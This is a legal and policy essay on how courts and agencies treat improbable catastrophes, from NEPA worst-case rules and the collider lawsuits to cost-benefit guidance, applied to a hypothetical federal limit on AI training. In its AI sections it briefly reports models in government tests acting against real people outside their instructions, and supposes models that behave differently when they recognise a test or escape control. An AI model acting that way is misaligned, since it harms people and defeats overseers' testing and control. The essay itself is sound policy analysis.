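Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued binding rules for these statements in 1978. One rule applied when an agency could not obtain important facts because they cost too much or were beyond the state of the art. The agency then had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the harm. If it went ahead, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how likely it was. The Council added the probability requirement after commenters complained that agencies would otherwise dwell on remote disasters.

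The leading case on the 1978 rule arose in Texas. The Army Corps of Engineers had approved an oil terminal in Galveston Bay for supertankers of up to 320,000 tons, where the average tanker was about 50,000 tons. The bay is a nursery for wildlife, and 98 percent of Texas's commercial fishing depends on fish that spend part of their lives there. The Corps had modelled how an average spill would spread over 24 hours and predicted from this that any spill would do only minor damage to the bay as a whole. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted it to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo.

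The trial judge called such an analysis guesswork, but in *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, Judge Gee (1983) wrote for an appeals court that disagreed. The Corps had to consider the disaster even though it was unlikely, because officials could weigh the low probability when deciding whether to issue the permits. The analysis had to project further from real information, such as what the Corps knew about the bay's tides and currents, but the method did not have to be as accurate as the Corps's 24-hour model. After doing the analysis, the Corps could still approve the terminal.

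This arrangement separates describing a catastrophe from deciding what to do about it, which avoids some of the trouble with the benzene test. Officials and the public learn about the unlikely disaster, and nobody has to stop a project because of it. The weakness is that an agency can describe the loss of a whole bay, call it improbable and proceed as planned.

### From the worst case to credible science

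In August 1983 the Council proposed guidance under which agencies would have to analyse a worst case only if it passed an initial probability threshold. An article in the Environmental Law Reporter (1983) objected that this would defeat the rule's purpose, since worst-case analysis was the best practicable way to deal with improbable disasters, such as the failure of a dam near an earthquake fault. The Council withdrew the proposal, but critics of the original rule kept pressing for change.

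The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) replaced its requirement for worst-case analysis, which it considered unproductive because it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". An agency that could not obtain information now had to say so, explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harm by generally accepted methods. It still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support, did not rest on "pure conjecture" and stayed within the bounds of reason. The EU judges in Pfizer's case set a similar limit on conjecture, but theirs applied to governments that wanted to restrict a product, whereas the American rule applied to agencies describing the dangers of their own projects.

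The 1985 draft required credible scientific support for the catastrophic impacts themselves, but the final rule required it for the analysis of those impacts instead. This change is useful for disasters that have never happened, because scientists can study the steps that might lead to one even though they can't observe the disaster itself.

Weiss's *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements* describes the 1986 rule as a probability threshold, but the rule had no numerical cutoff, and for catastrophes the quality of the evidence mattered more than the probability. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact quite well, so an agency could discuss one even if it was very unlikely. A purely speculative disaster would not qualify, even if its true probability were much higher.

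The Supreme Court approved the change in a case about a ski resort. The Forest Service had permitted the resort on a mountain in Washington State, near the winter range of the state's largest migratory deer herd. It thought the herd might shrink by 15 percent, while the state's game department feared a loss of more than half. An appeals court ordered a worst-case analysis even though the Council had abolished the requirement, because it thought the 1978 rule had only written down what judges already demanded.

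In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), Justice Stevens rejected that theory for a unanimous Court. Earlier judges had required agencies to describe harms despite uncertainty, but not to do so through a worst-case analysis. He wrote that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even knowing that the project would destroy the entire deer herd.

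Tsuda, a Boston attorney, argues that courts and agencies now wrongly interpret the Act as giving no coherent instructions on improbable catastrophes. He would limit agencies' power where a mistaken prediction would do the most harm. His proposal goes much further than *Sigler*, which left the Corps free to build.

Even the 1986 wording no longer binds agencies. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) recounts that an appeals court held in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* (2024) that the Council on Environmental Quality had no authority to issue binding rules. President Trump then revoked the 1977 order on which the Council had relied. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew all of its environmental rules from 11 April 2025, and its final rule of the same name (2026) confirmed the withdrawal in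 January 2026. The Act itself remains, and each agency now follows its own procedures. Law professor Farber's *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) proposes using the 1986 wording as a template for cost-benefit analysis of dangers such as runaway AI.

### Zero releases from buried waste

While agencies were still under the worst-case rule, the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that a disaster would not happen. The commission had to account for radioactive waste when it licensed power plants. It expected the government to bury the waste in deep salt deposits, and it told its licensing boards to assume that nothing would leak once the site was sealed. The boards could not reconsider this assumption for individual plants. An article in the Environmental Law Reporter (1983) quotes a critic who complained that this meant assuming the waste would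 have no effect on the human race for at least 250,000 years.

The Commission admitted that water might get in after an earthquake, a meteor strike or human digging, and it called the evidence that a suitable site existed "tentative but favorable". An appeals court found the rule arbitrary because it prevented these uncertainties from ever affecting a licensing decision. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), in an opinion by Justice O'Connor.

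She gave three reasons. The Commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose, and was not choosing a site or a method of disposal. It had overestimated other releases, for instance by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the site was sealed. And it was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should be most deferential.

Her second reason works only for small errors. Overestimating a routine release of gas can make up for slightly underestimating later leaks, but not for treating the risk of a catastrophe as zero. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a leak that would do $100 billion of damage. The most likely outcome by far is no leak, but the expected damage is $1 billion. Replacing the range of outcomes with the most likely one leaves out the part that matters most when the harm is extreme.

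The Commission's staff had, however, examined that part. They modelled how contaminated water would travel and found that all but the most improbable events would have small consequences. A lawyer defending the rule told the Supreme Court that, by the time groundwater carried the material to the surface, even the most exposed person would receive roughly the natural background dose. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, writes that the Court has sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. The Court allowed this in *Baltimore Gas*, but an agency that assumed zero risk without such modelling would have a much weaker case.

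OSHA lost the benzene case because it restricted an industry without first finding that the risk was significant, while the Commission won even though it licensed an industry on the assumption that a risk was zero. The statutes differed, and the Commission had done more analysis, but together the rulings make it easier for an agency to disregard an uncertain danger than to regulate one.

### A federal limit on AI training

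Congress has passed no statute that plainly lets an agency limit AI training. Suppose it passed one modelled on the workplace safety law, allowing an agency to set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to protect the public from AI. The agency then forbids training any model with more than a fixed amount of computing power without its approval, and a developer sues.

Under the reasoning in the benzene case, the agency would have to find that training above the limit poses a significant risk and that the limit would reduce it. It could not rely on the claim that every larger model carries some chance of catastrophe and that developers have failed to prove otherwise. OSHA's carcinogen policy relied on the same kind of claim about exposure to benzene.

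The agency's strongest evidence would be on cyberattacks. It could cite the British government's tests, in which models broke into a hardened simulated network, but it would still have to connect those results to the limit. OSHA extrapolated from high doses down to low ones, whereas an AI regulator would extrapolate from today's models up to larger ones that nobody has built. The developer would answer that the limit fails to single out the dangerous models, because better algorithms can make a smaller model just as dangerous. To respond, the agency would need data on how dangerous abilities grow with computing power, and a reason for choosing its threshold over a higher one. It would also have to explain why a milder rule, such as compulsory testing before release, would not be enough.

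For loss of control, the agency could show that models have attacked real people without being instructed to. It would struggle to show that the chance of a permanent loss of control more likely than not exceeds any particular figure. If it treated 1 in 1,000 as significant, and qualified experts were evenly split over whether the chance was above or below that, Stevens's allowance for cautious assumptions would let it side with the more worried half, provided their view had reputable scientific support. But he based that allowance partly on the workplace statute, which told OSHA to use the "best available evidence", and an AI statute might not contain that phrase. The agency should also state how many people could die and argue that severity is part of significance, because a court will not make that argument for it.

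The environmental cases would apply more directly if the government approved or built a large AI project. Even then, officials would at most have to describe the danger before going ahead, and a court might not count losing control of an AI system as an environmental effect.

A further obstacle is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, judges had accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find the agency's view persuasive, but they owe it no deference merely because the text is unclear.

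This would matter most if an agency tried to limit AI training under an old statute on product safety or trade. The agency would have to convince judges that its interpretation was the best one. Judges would also ask whether Congress had clearly authorised a decision of such economic importance, a requirement the Court made explicit in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Stevens reasoned similarly in 1980, when he refused to assume that Congress had given OSHA sweeping power without "a clear mandate". An agency that interpreted a strict AI statute loosely, to spare developers, would also get no deference.

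After *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but they can still defer to agencies on facts and predictions. They would therefore decide whether "significant risk" includes a tiny chance of an enormous harm. How dangerous the next generation of models will be is a scientific prediction, so the agency could still cite *Baltimore Gas* to ask for deference. The Court made the same distinction in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), where it told judges to give substantial deference to agencies' reasonable conclusions in environmental reviews.

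Congress could settle much of this when it writes the statute. It could explicitly give the agency power to limit training and define a significant risk by severity as well as probability. It could also require developers to prove that a model is safe to train, as it has required makers of some toxic substances to prove that their products are safe.

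## The particle collider lawsuits: one feared catastrophe before German and American courts

The antibiotic and benzene rulings concerned different hazards, so it is hard to tell how much they differed because of the law and how much because of the facts. Particle colliders allow a closer comparison, because courts in Germany and the United States both heard claims that a collider might destroy the Earth. The American judge Richard Posner also did a cost-benefit analysis of a similar claim.

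A collider accelerates subatomic particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study the results. The lawsuits were about the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva that belongs to CERN, the European nuclear research organisation. Critics feared that it would create a microscopic black hole, which would pull in surrounding matter and grow until it consumed the planet. Posner wrote about an older machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which started up in 2000. Critics of that machine feared it would create a "strangelet", a clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, which physicists think highly unlikely, one could fuse with nearby nuclei and convert them into strange matter, until the whole Earth was a ball about 100 metres across.

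CERN's safety group, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), examined black holes, strangelets and other hypothetical objects and found no risk from them. Physicists have several arguments about black holes. The collider may not have enough energy to make one. If it did, the black hole should evaporate at once, according to a theory by Stephen Hawking. Even if Hawking was wrong, cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been hitting the atmosphere at comparable or higher energies for billions of years. They have already caused about as many such collisions on Earth as a million Large Hadron Colliders would, without destroying the planet. Finally, very dense stars, such as white dwarfs and neutron stars, could not exist if microscopic black holes could swallow them.

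### The Kalkar reactor and residual risk

German law on extreme risks developed around nuclear power. In December 1972 officials granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar in western Germany. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An administrative court thought parliament should have written more specific rules for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

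In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. The court thought the Act's open wording protected people better than fixed safety limits would, because it forced officials to keep up with the science. Under a looser standard, such as "generally recognized technical rules", an agency need only find out what most practising engineers think, and that view lags behind new technology.

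The judges also held that the probability of a reactor accident must be as low as possible, and that the worse the potential harm, the lower it must be. But the law does not require certainty. If parliament demanded a guarantee against every conceivable harm, it would be ignoring the limits of human knowledge, and officials could license hardly any technology. Officials should therefore use "practical reason" and may issue a licence once a disaster appears practically impossible according to the best current science. All citizens have to bear the remaining uncertainty, called residual risk, because it is an inescapable part of living in a technological society.

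The judges did not say how low a probability counted as "practically impossible". They left officials to decide how much risk was acceptable, and parliament to reconsider its choice if new developments called it into question. Courts, they reasoned, had no legal criteria for replacing those judgments with their own. Germany finished building the reactor in the 1980s but never ran it, largely because of political opposition from the state government.

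### The complaint about CERN

A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, brought the German collider case. She wanted Germany to use its position as one of CERN's 20 member states to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already reached. She thought that, in the worst case, the planet had less than five years left. After two administrative courts turned her down, she complained to the Constitutional Court that Germany was failing to protect her right to life.

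In a preliminary ruling, the German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) excused the complainant from the usual requirement to finish the ordinary proceedings first. The collider would probably reach the energy she feared before those proceedings ended, and if she was right, a later judgment would be useless. This point matters for any irreversible harm.

The judges then stated a rule that seems very favourable to her. The greater the potential harm to life, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. Where a scientific project might cause harm "of apocalyptic proportions", that outcome must be practically excluded. The state must take precautions if scientists are discussing a comprehensible way for the catastrophe to happen, or if experts at least cannot completely rule one out. If the state itself is taking part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

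She lost because the rule applies only after someone has coherently explained how the harm could occur. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found that she had not given "a coherent account" of this. The judges said such an account must respond to the counterarguments at a reasonable technical level, and cannot rest on a general distrust of the laws of physics or on supporting ideas that contradict well-established knowledge. The complainant also may not invent, for one particular experiment, a chain of causes that nobody could test independently. She herself said that some of her supporting ideas, which she called "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", were unpublished and not even worked out in outline.

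She also argued that the state had to refute the warnings empirically before the experiments could go ahead. The judges replied that this would let anyone block any research project by making up a suitable disaster. They held to this even though the feared harm was the destruction of the Earth. A huge potential harm obliges the state to act on a warning only if the warning is substantiated on other grounds. The case differed from Kalkar, where everyone agreed that the reactor would contain deadly radioactive material and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it.

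The German judges consider evidence first and severity second. This avoids the main problem with multiplying probability by severity, which is that a large enough imagined disaster could justify almost anything. The drawback is that the state's obligations jump sharply. The state need do nothing about a warning that falls just short of coherence, but a slightly better warning may require it to practically exclude the disaster.

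The complainant's second difficulty was that German judges do not settle scientific disputes themselves. They ask only whether the government has considered the defensible scientific views and made a responsible assessment, and here it had. The minority of scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Those models depended on many uncertain assumptions, which the majority considered impossible. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* describes a later German ruling that also relied on CERN's safety reports from 2003 and 2008.

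### Sancho v. Department of Energy

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner filed their lawsuit in Hawaii in March 2008. They feared the collider could produce black holes, strangelets and a runaway reaction from magnetic monopoles, which are hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole. They sued CERN and two US federal agencies, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. American environmental law requires an impact statement only for a "major Federal action", so the case depended on how much of the collider was American.

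In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the United States had contributed $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent. In earlier cases, federal shares of up to 10 percent had not been enough to make a project federal. The United States could attend meetings of CERN's council but could not vote. The judge therefore dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. She considered a brief filed by three physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, but did not rule on whether the collider was safe.

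The plaintiffs had also relied on the European precautionary principle. Judge Gillmor rejected that argument at the hearing because the United States had never made the principle part of its law, by treaty or otherwise. She acknowledged that the debate concerned people other than physicists too, but thought it belonged in the political process.

Wagner appealed and lost for a different reason. To sue in a federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could put right. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that injury requires a "credible threat of harm" and that Wagner had only a speculative fear. Even if he had shown an injury, an order to write an impact statement would not have stopped the collider, because the American government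 did not control CERN. CERN was not a party because the plaintiffs had never properly served it with the lawsuit.

The appeal judges did not explain what would have made the threat credible, and their three-page decision contains no physics. They were probably right that an American impact statement would have made no difference. But by then both the American and German challenges had failed without a judge deciding how dangerous the collider was. Even so, the German ruling is more useful to a later complainant, because the court explained what evidence she would need and what the government would then have to do.

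Johnson (2009), a law professor, considered how a court that reached the merits should handle a request to halt the collider. Johnson argued that judges who cannot settle the physics can still examine how people produced the safety assessment, including whether they had a stake in the answer. It is fair to ask this about the 2008 report, since four of the five people who wrote it worked at CERN. Their stake does not show that they were wrong, and few people outside particle physics could have done the work.

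### Posner's calculation

Posner tried to do what the courts had avoided, in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a critical review of the book, sets out his figures. He began with the value of a human life, and took two controversial steps. For risks below one in a million, he cut the usual value of a statistical life about a hundredfold, to $50,000. He also doubled the number of deaths, to account for future people who would never be born. With 6 billion people alive at the time, extinction would cost:

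6 billion × 2 × $50,000 = $600 trillion

Posner put the chance of a strangelet disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, which made the expected loss $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the collider's ten-year life after discounting at 3 percent. He assumed the research was worth $250 million a year. The collider's benefits exceeded its other costs by $400 million, so including the expected loss left a net loss of $100 million. By this calculation, the collider should not have been built.

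The result depends almost entirely on the probability. Two teams of scientists, one at Brookhaven and one at CERN, had calculated upper limits for it, and Posner picked a number between them. The table keeps his other figures and changes only the probability.

| Annual probability | Where it comes from | Expected loss over ten years | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | Brookhaven team, pessimistic case | $100 billion | −$100 billion |
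| 1 in 500,000 | Brookhaven team, main case | $10 billion | −$10 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 500 million | CERN team | $10 million | +$390 million |
| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven team, optimistic case | $10,000 | +$400 million |

A break-even analysis, which calculates how likely a harm must be for avoiding it to be worth the cost, makes the weakness clearer. On Posner's figures, the collider breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 12 million a year, very close to the number he chose. The result also depends on the period the risk covers. *The End of the World As We Know It?*, Hemel's Harvard Crimson article about the book, gives 1 in 10 million as the risk for the whole decade. On that reading, the expected loss is about $50 million and the collider easily passes the cost-benefit test. However, Posner's calculations fit the annual figure.

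The other assumptions are also fragile. Posner justified the hundredfold cut partly by observing that people tend to ignore very small risks, but Parson points out that they often overestimate such risks when the danger is unfamiliar or dreaded. Without the cut, extinction costs $60 quadrillion, and the collider fails the cost-benefit test even at the CERN team's 1 in 500 million. If the research is worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider barely covers its costs even before the risk of extinction is counted. Posner suspected that the true benefits might be close to zero.

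Parson concludes that the calculation helps to frame the question but not to answer it, because the numbers can vary so much and because the choice depends partly on how much a society values knowledge. An Australian Treasury lecture (2026) accepts that expected values are harder to use when nobody can specify the probabilities, but argues that giving up cost-benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way to think about the scale of extinction. Both points seem right about Posner's calculation. It could not settle whether Congress should close the collider, but it does show that "extremely unlikely" is not a sufficient answer when the possible loss is $600 trillion, and that someone has to give reasons to think the probability is well below 1 in 12 million.

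### When the safety argument might be wrong

Physicists thought they could show this. Hemel asked several at Harvard about Posner's claim, and all of them dismissed it. One said that an accelerator near Chicago had for years concentrated more energy than Brookhaven's, and another said that cosmic rays had long been hitting the Moon without turning it into strange matter. Posner had anticipated the point about the Moon. He argued that a cosmic ray hitting a stationary target tends to scatter the nuclei, so they are less likely to clump together than after a head-on collision.

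A more general objection comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, which uses the Large Hadron Collider as a test case. When experts report a tiny probability of disaster, they are reporting the probability if their argument is sound. But the theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or someone might have made a mistake in the calculation. If *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability of a disaster *X* is:

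P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report estimates the annual risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the annual risk is 1 in 10,000. The second half of the formula then comes to 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate. Posner's figure is also 1 in 10 million, and at that risk the collider fails his test.

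Such mistakes do happen. An early draft of the Brookhaven assessment put its main upper limit at 1 in 5 million, and a later version put it at 1 in 500,000, ten times higher. Posner's own book has a tenfold arithmetic error in its section on climate change. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo overlooked how one form of lithium would react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

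Nobody knows what value to put in the second half of the formula. A flawed safety argument does not make disaster likely, since most things are safe even when the argument for their safety is bad. The 1-in-10,000 figure above is invented, and an opponent of any technology could invent a larger one. The German judges would have rejected the possibility of a flawed argument as a reason to stop the collider, because relying on it amounts to a general distrust of physics. But it is a good reason to check the safety argument more carefully.

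The best response is to find several arguments that do not depend on each other. If three arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. The case against dangerous black holes comes fairly close to this. The cosmic-ray argument works even if Hawking's theory is false, because it relies on what has happened, not on a prediction of how black holes behave. Its main weakness is that anything a cosmic ray creates moves so fast that it might pass through the Earth, while a collider could create something slow enough to stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes, and these stars have survived. The arguments share some physics, so their errors are not completely independent, but together they are much stronger than any one of them.

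### How far the comparison extends to AI

As with the colliders, a single failure of advanced AI could kill everyone, and the experts who best understand the technology often work for the organisations building it. American environmental law excludes warnings that are "pure conjecture", and the German coherence test would exclude many imaginable AI disasters for much the same reason.

The analogy fails most clearly on the safety record. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon and neutron stars many times at energies similar to a collider's, and those bodies have survived. There is no such natural evidence about AI systems that are more capable than people and can copy themselves. Developers have records of how earlier models behaved, but people worry most about models that will be more capable than those.

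CERN's physicists said that their machine was safe, whereas some leading AI developers have warned about their own technology. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, and some critics suspect that the companies benefit from making their products sound powerful. But a German court could hardly accuse a complainant of relying on isolated warnings if the developers had made them. She could also cite the British government's tests, in which models acted against real people outside their instructions, as evidence for the early steps of a loss of control. She would still have to explain the later steps, and the judges might find that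 part of her account coherent or speculative. It would at least not contradict an established theory, since none exists for how such systems will behave.

Even with a coherent account, she would probably lose. She would also have to show that the state had done nothing or that its measures were completely inadequate, and the government could cite the EU's AI rules in response. The judges in the CERN case left open whether Germany must protect people from dangers created by an international organisation to which it belongs, and Germany has even less influence over a private company in California. Her position would be stronger if the German government were building the AI system itself, because the state would then have to refrain from the activity, not merely regulate it.

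An American plaintiff could use the developers' own warnings to argue that the threat was credible. Most of the developers are also within reach of American courts, unlike CERN. But the plaintiff would have to identify a law that the defendant had broken, and the environmental statute in *Sancho* binds federal agencies, not private companies. Even if the plaintiff won, an order against one AI developer would leave its competitors free to continue, whereas closing Brookhaven's collider would have removed the whole risk from that machine.

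Posner's method gives a clearer result for AI, since many published estimates of the risk of extinction are thousands of times higher than his figure for the collider. The objection about flawed safety arguments is also more serious for AI. A developer might argue that a model is safe because it did nothing dangerous in testing, but the testers may have missed an ability, or the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. If there is a 1-in-100 chance that such an argument is wrong, and a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is at least 1 in 10,000, even if the developer reports a smaller number. To support a much lower figure, the developer would need arguments that do not depend on the same tests, such as evidence that people could contain the model if it misbehaved.

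## White House guidance on cost-benefit analysis and catastrophes

Posner could choose his own price for a human life and his own discount rate, but federal agencies have less freedom. When they analyse a major rule, they have to follow Circular A-4, in which the Office of Management and Budget (the White House budget office) explains how to carry out each step, from setting the baseline to choosing the discount rate.

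The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a branch of the White House budget office, reviews the result. The agency sends the office a draft before proposing a rule to the public and again before making the rule final, and the reviewers can ask for changes or send the draft back. They concentrate on significant rules, which include those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. A federal limit on AI training would almost certainly qualify, but a cheap rule on reporting AI accidents might not. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, wants the office to review any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk, because even a minor rule can have large consequences.

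### The 2003 text, the 2023 revision and the return

Under the original 2003 text, agencies should express uncertainty as probabilities where they can, and should do so formally for rules with effects of $1 billion or more a year. Where the science is too uncertain for that, they may describe several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each is. They should add any information that helps readers judge which is most likely, and consider doing more research before issuing the rule.

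Farber complains that agencies get no help constructing the scenarios or using them. Suppose an agency drafts a licensing rule for large AI models and describes three futures: nothing goes wrong, criminals use a model to shut down a power grid, or people lose control of a model. The agency can comply with the 2003 text by presenting all three, but it still has no method for deciding whether the rule is worth its cost.

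In January 2021 President Biden asked the budget office to modernise regulatory review and consider the interests of future generations. The office published a draft revision of Circular A-4 in 2023. A footnote encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. The draft also asked agencies to look for several kinds of uncertainty from the start and compare models where they disagree.

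LawAI welcomed the footnote but thought it too weak. Under the draft, an agency had to look far enough ahead to cover all the "important" effects "likely" to result from a rule. A disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening is not likely in the ordinary sense, so an agency could have left it out. LawAI asked the office to state that the two words cover very improbable catastrophes, and to set a minimum period for every analysis.

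LawAI also wanted more guidance on irreversible harms. The draft mentioned "real options" analysis, a way of valuing the freedom to decide later. Suppose that delaying an AI project by a year costs $50 billion, and that research during that year has a 1 percent chance of revealing an irreversible $10 trillion disaster in time to prevent it. Waiting is then worth $100 billion, twice its cost. An analyst who compares only building now with never building would miss the value of waiting.

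The budget office issued the final revision in November 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text.

| | 2003 text, reinstated in 2025 | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rates | 3% and 7%, with an optional lower rate for effects on later generations | 2%, falling for effects in the distant future |
| Uncertainty without probabilities | Scenarios, and a suggestion to do more research | Scenarios, with more attention to competing models |
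| Catastrophes | No specific guidance | In the draft, a footnote on costs to future generations |

### Discount rates and the timing of a catastrophe

Economists discount future losses because money invested today will grow. A loss of *L* dollars in *t* years, at an annual discount rate of *r*, has a present value of:

L ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

The 7 percent rate in the 2003 text is an estimate of what private investment earns before tax. The 3 percent rate comes from the return on long-term government debt after inflation. That return later fell, which is the main reason the 2023 rate was lower. For a loss of $1 trillion, the choice of rate has these effects:

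| When the loss happens | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $820 billion | $744 billion | $508 billion |
| In 100 years | $138 billion | $52 billion | $1.2 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 percent makes the present value of a loss a century away about 120 times smaller, but reduces that of a loss a decade away by less than half. Climate economists argue bitterly about discount rates because most of the damage they study is far in the future. People who worry about AI mostly expect harm within a decade or two, so the return to the 2003 rates is a smaller setback for them than it looks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones can justify large spending without giving future generations any weight.

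The discount rate matters again if an analyst also counts the people who would have been born later if humanity had not gone extinct. Most of them would have lived centuries from now, and at 7 percent their lives add almost nothing to the total.

The falling discount rates in the 2023 revision have a mathematical justification. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent. The analyst should average the present values, not the rates. One dollar in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1 percent and about a tenth of a cent at 7 percent. The average is 18.5 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7 percent. For a dollar one year away, the same method gives 3.9 percent. The further away the dollar is, the closer the equivalent rate gets to the lowest plausible rate. Farber reports a consensus among economists for declining rates, as a hedge against the chance that later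 generations turn out poorer than expected.

The British formula for the discount rate includes a term, also written *L*, for the annual likelihood of an event so devastating that it wipes out all the returns from a project. LawAI praises the formula for taking such risks into account, but its effect may be the opposite of what LawAI wants. Raising *L* by one percentage point cuts the present value of a benefit 50 years away by almost 40 percent. That makes sense for a bridge, which would be useless after the catastrophe. But the later benefits of a programme meant to prevent the catastrophe also count for less as the danger grows, unless the analyst credits the programme with lowering *L*.

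LawAI also suggests considering a zero discount rate for irreversible harms, because nobody can invest a resource that no longer exists. But at a zero rate, harms in the distant future count as much as harms today. A harm of $1 million a year forever has a present value of $50 million at 2 percent, but at zero percent the total has no limit, and an agency would have to spend any sum to prevent it.

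### Executive Order 14192

Executive Order 14192, which restored the 2003 text, also introduced a second test, in which officials count costs but not benefits. An agency that proposes a new rule must identify at least ten existing rules to repeal, and the savings from repeals must offset the new rule's costs. For the 2025 fiscal year, the total added cost of all new rules, minus those savings, had to be significantly less than zero.

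Suppose a rule requiring AI developers to test their models costs $500 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected benefit is $10 billion a year, twenty times its cost, so it easily passes the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that the agency still has to do. The offset, however, counts only costs. The agency must find $500 million of savings elsewhere, just as it would for a rule with no benefits, and the offset also leaves out any protection lost by repealing old rules.

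Supporters of such limits argue that agencies exaggerate the benefits of their own rules, and that costs add up across thousands of rules that each looked reasonable alone. The first argument has some force for catastrophes, because nobody can check a claimed reduction in the chance of something that has never happened. But a test that ignores benefits provides no way to distinguish well-supported claims from invented ones. It also most disadvantages rules meant to prevent catastrophes, because their costs are immediate and certain while their benefits are delayed and uncertain.

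The order exempts rules that concern national security or homeland security, which might include rules on AI models capable of serious cyberattacks or of helping to make biological weapons. A rule on loss of control would be harder to fit into those categories. An agency must also still obey a statute that requires it to act. A new AI regulator would have no old rules of its own to repeal, so it would need an exemption or a cost allowance from the budget office.

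### Break-even analysis

The 2003 text does recommend one tool that suits catastrophes. When an agency cannot put a figure on some of a rule's benefits, it can use break-even analysis, as in the collider example. For a programme against a catastrophe:

required cut in probability = cost of the programme ÷ loss from the catastrophe

A $10 billion programme that could avert a $10 trillion loss must therefore cut the probability of that loss by 0.1 percentage points. The required cut shrinks as the loss grows:

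| Loss the programme could avert | Required cut in probability |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $3.4 quadrillion (the deaths of all Americans, at $10 million each) | 0.0003 percentage points |

These figures assume that the loss would happen soon. If the $10 trillion loss lies ten years ahead, the programme must cut its probability by 0.12 percentage points at a 2 percent discount rate and 0.2 points at 7 percent. If the loss lies a century ahead, the programme must cut its probability by 0.7 points at 2 percent and 87 points at 7 percent, and hardly any programme could achieve a cut of 87 points.

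With this method, people who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree on the threshold, which leaves them a narrower question to argue about. But the threshold concerns how much the programme *changes* the probability, and that is often harder to judge than the probability itself. If the chance of the disaster is 1 percent, the $10 billion programme has to remove a tenth of it, but if the chance is 1 in 10,000, the programme falls short of the threshold even if it removes the danger completely. And if researchers have no idea how to make an advanced AI system safe, the money may achieve nothing, however high the risk.

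RAND, an American research organisation, has applied this reasoning to AI. In October 2025 it published a report on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. In March 2026 it used break-even analysis to assess a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI, under a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

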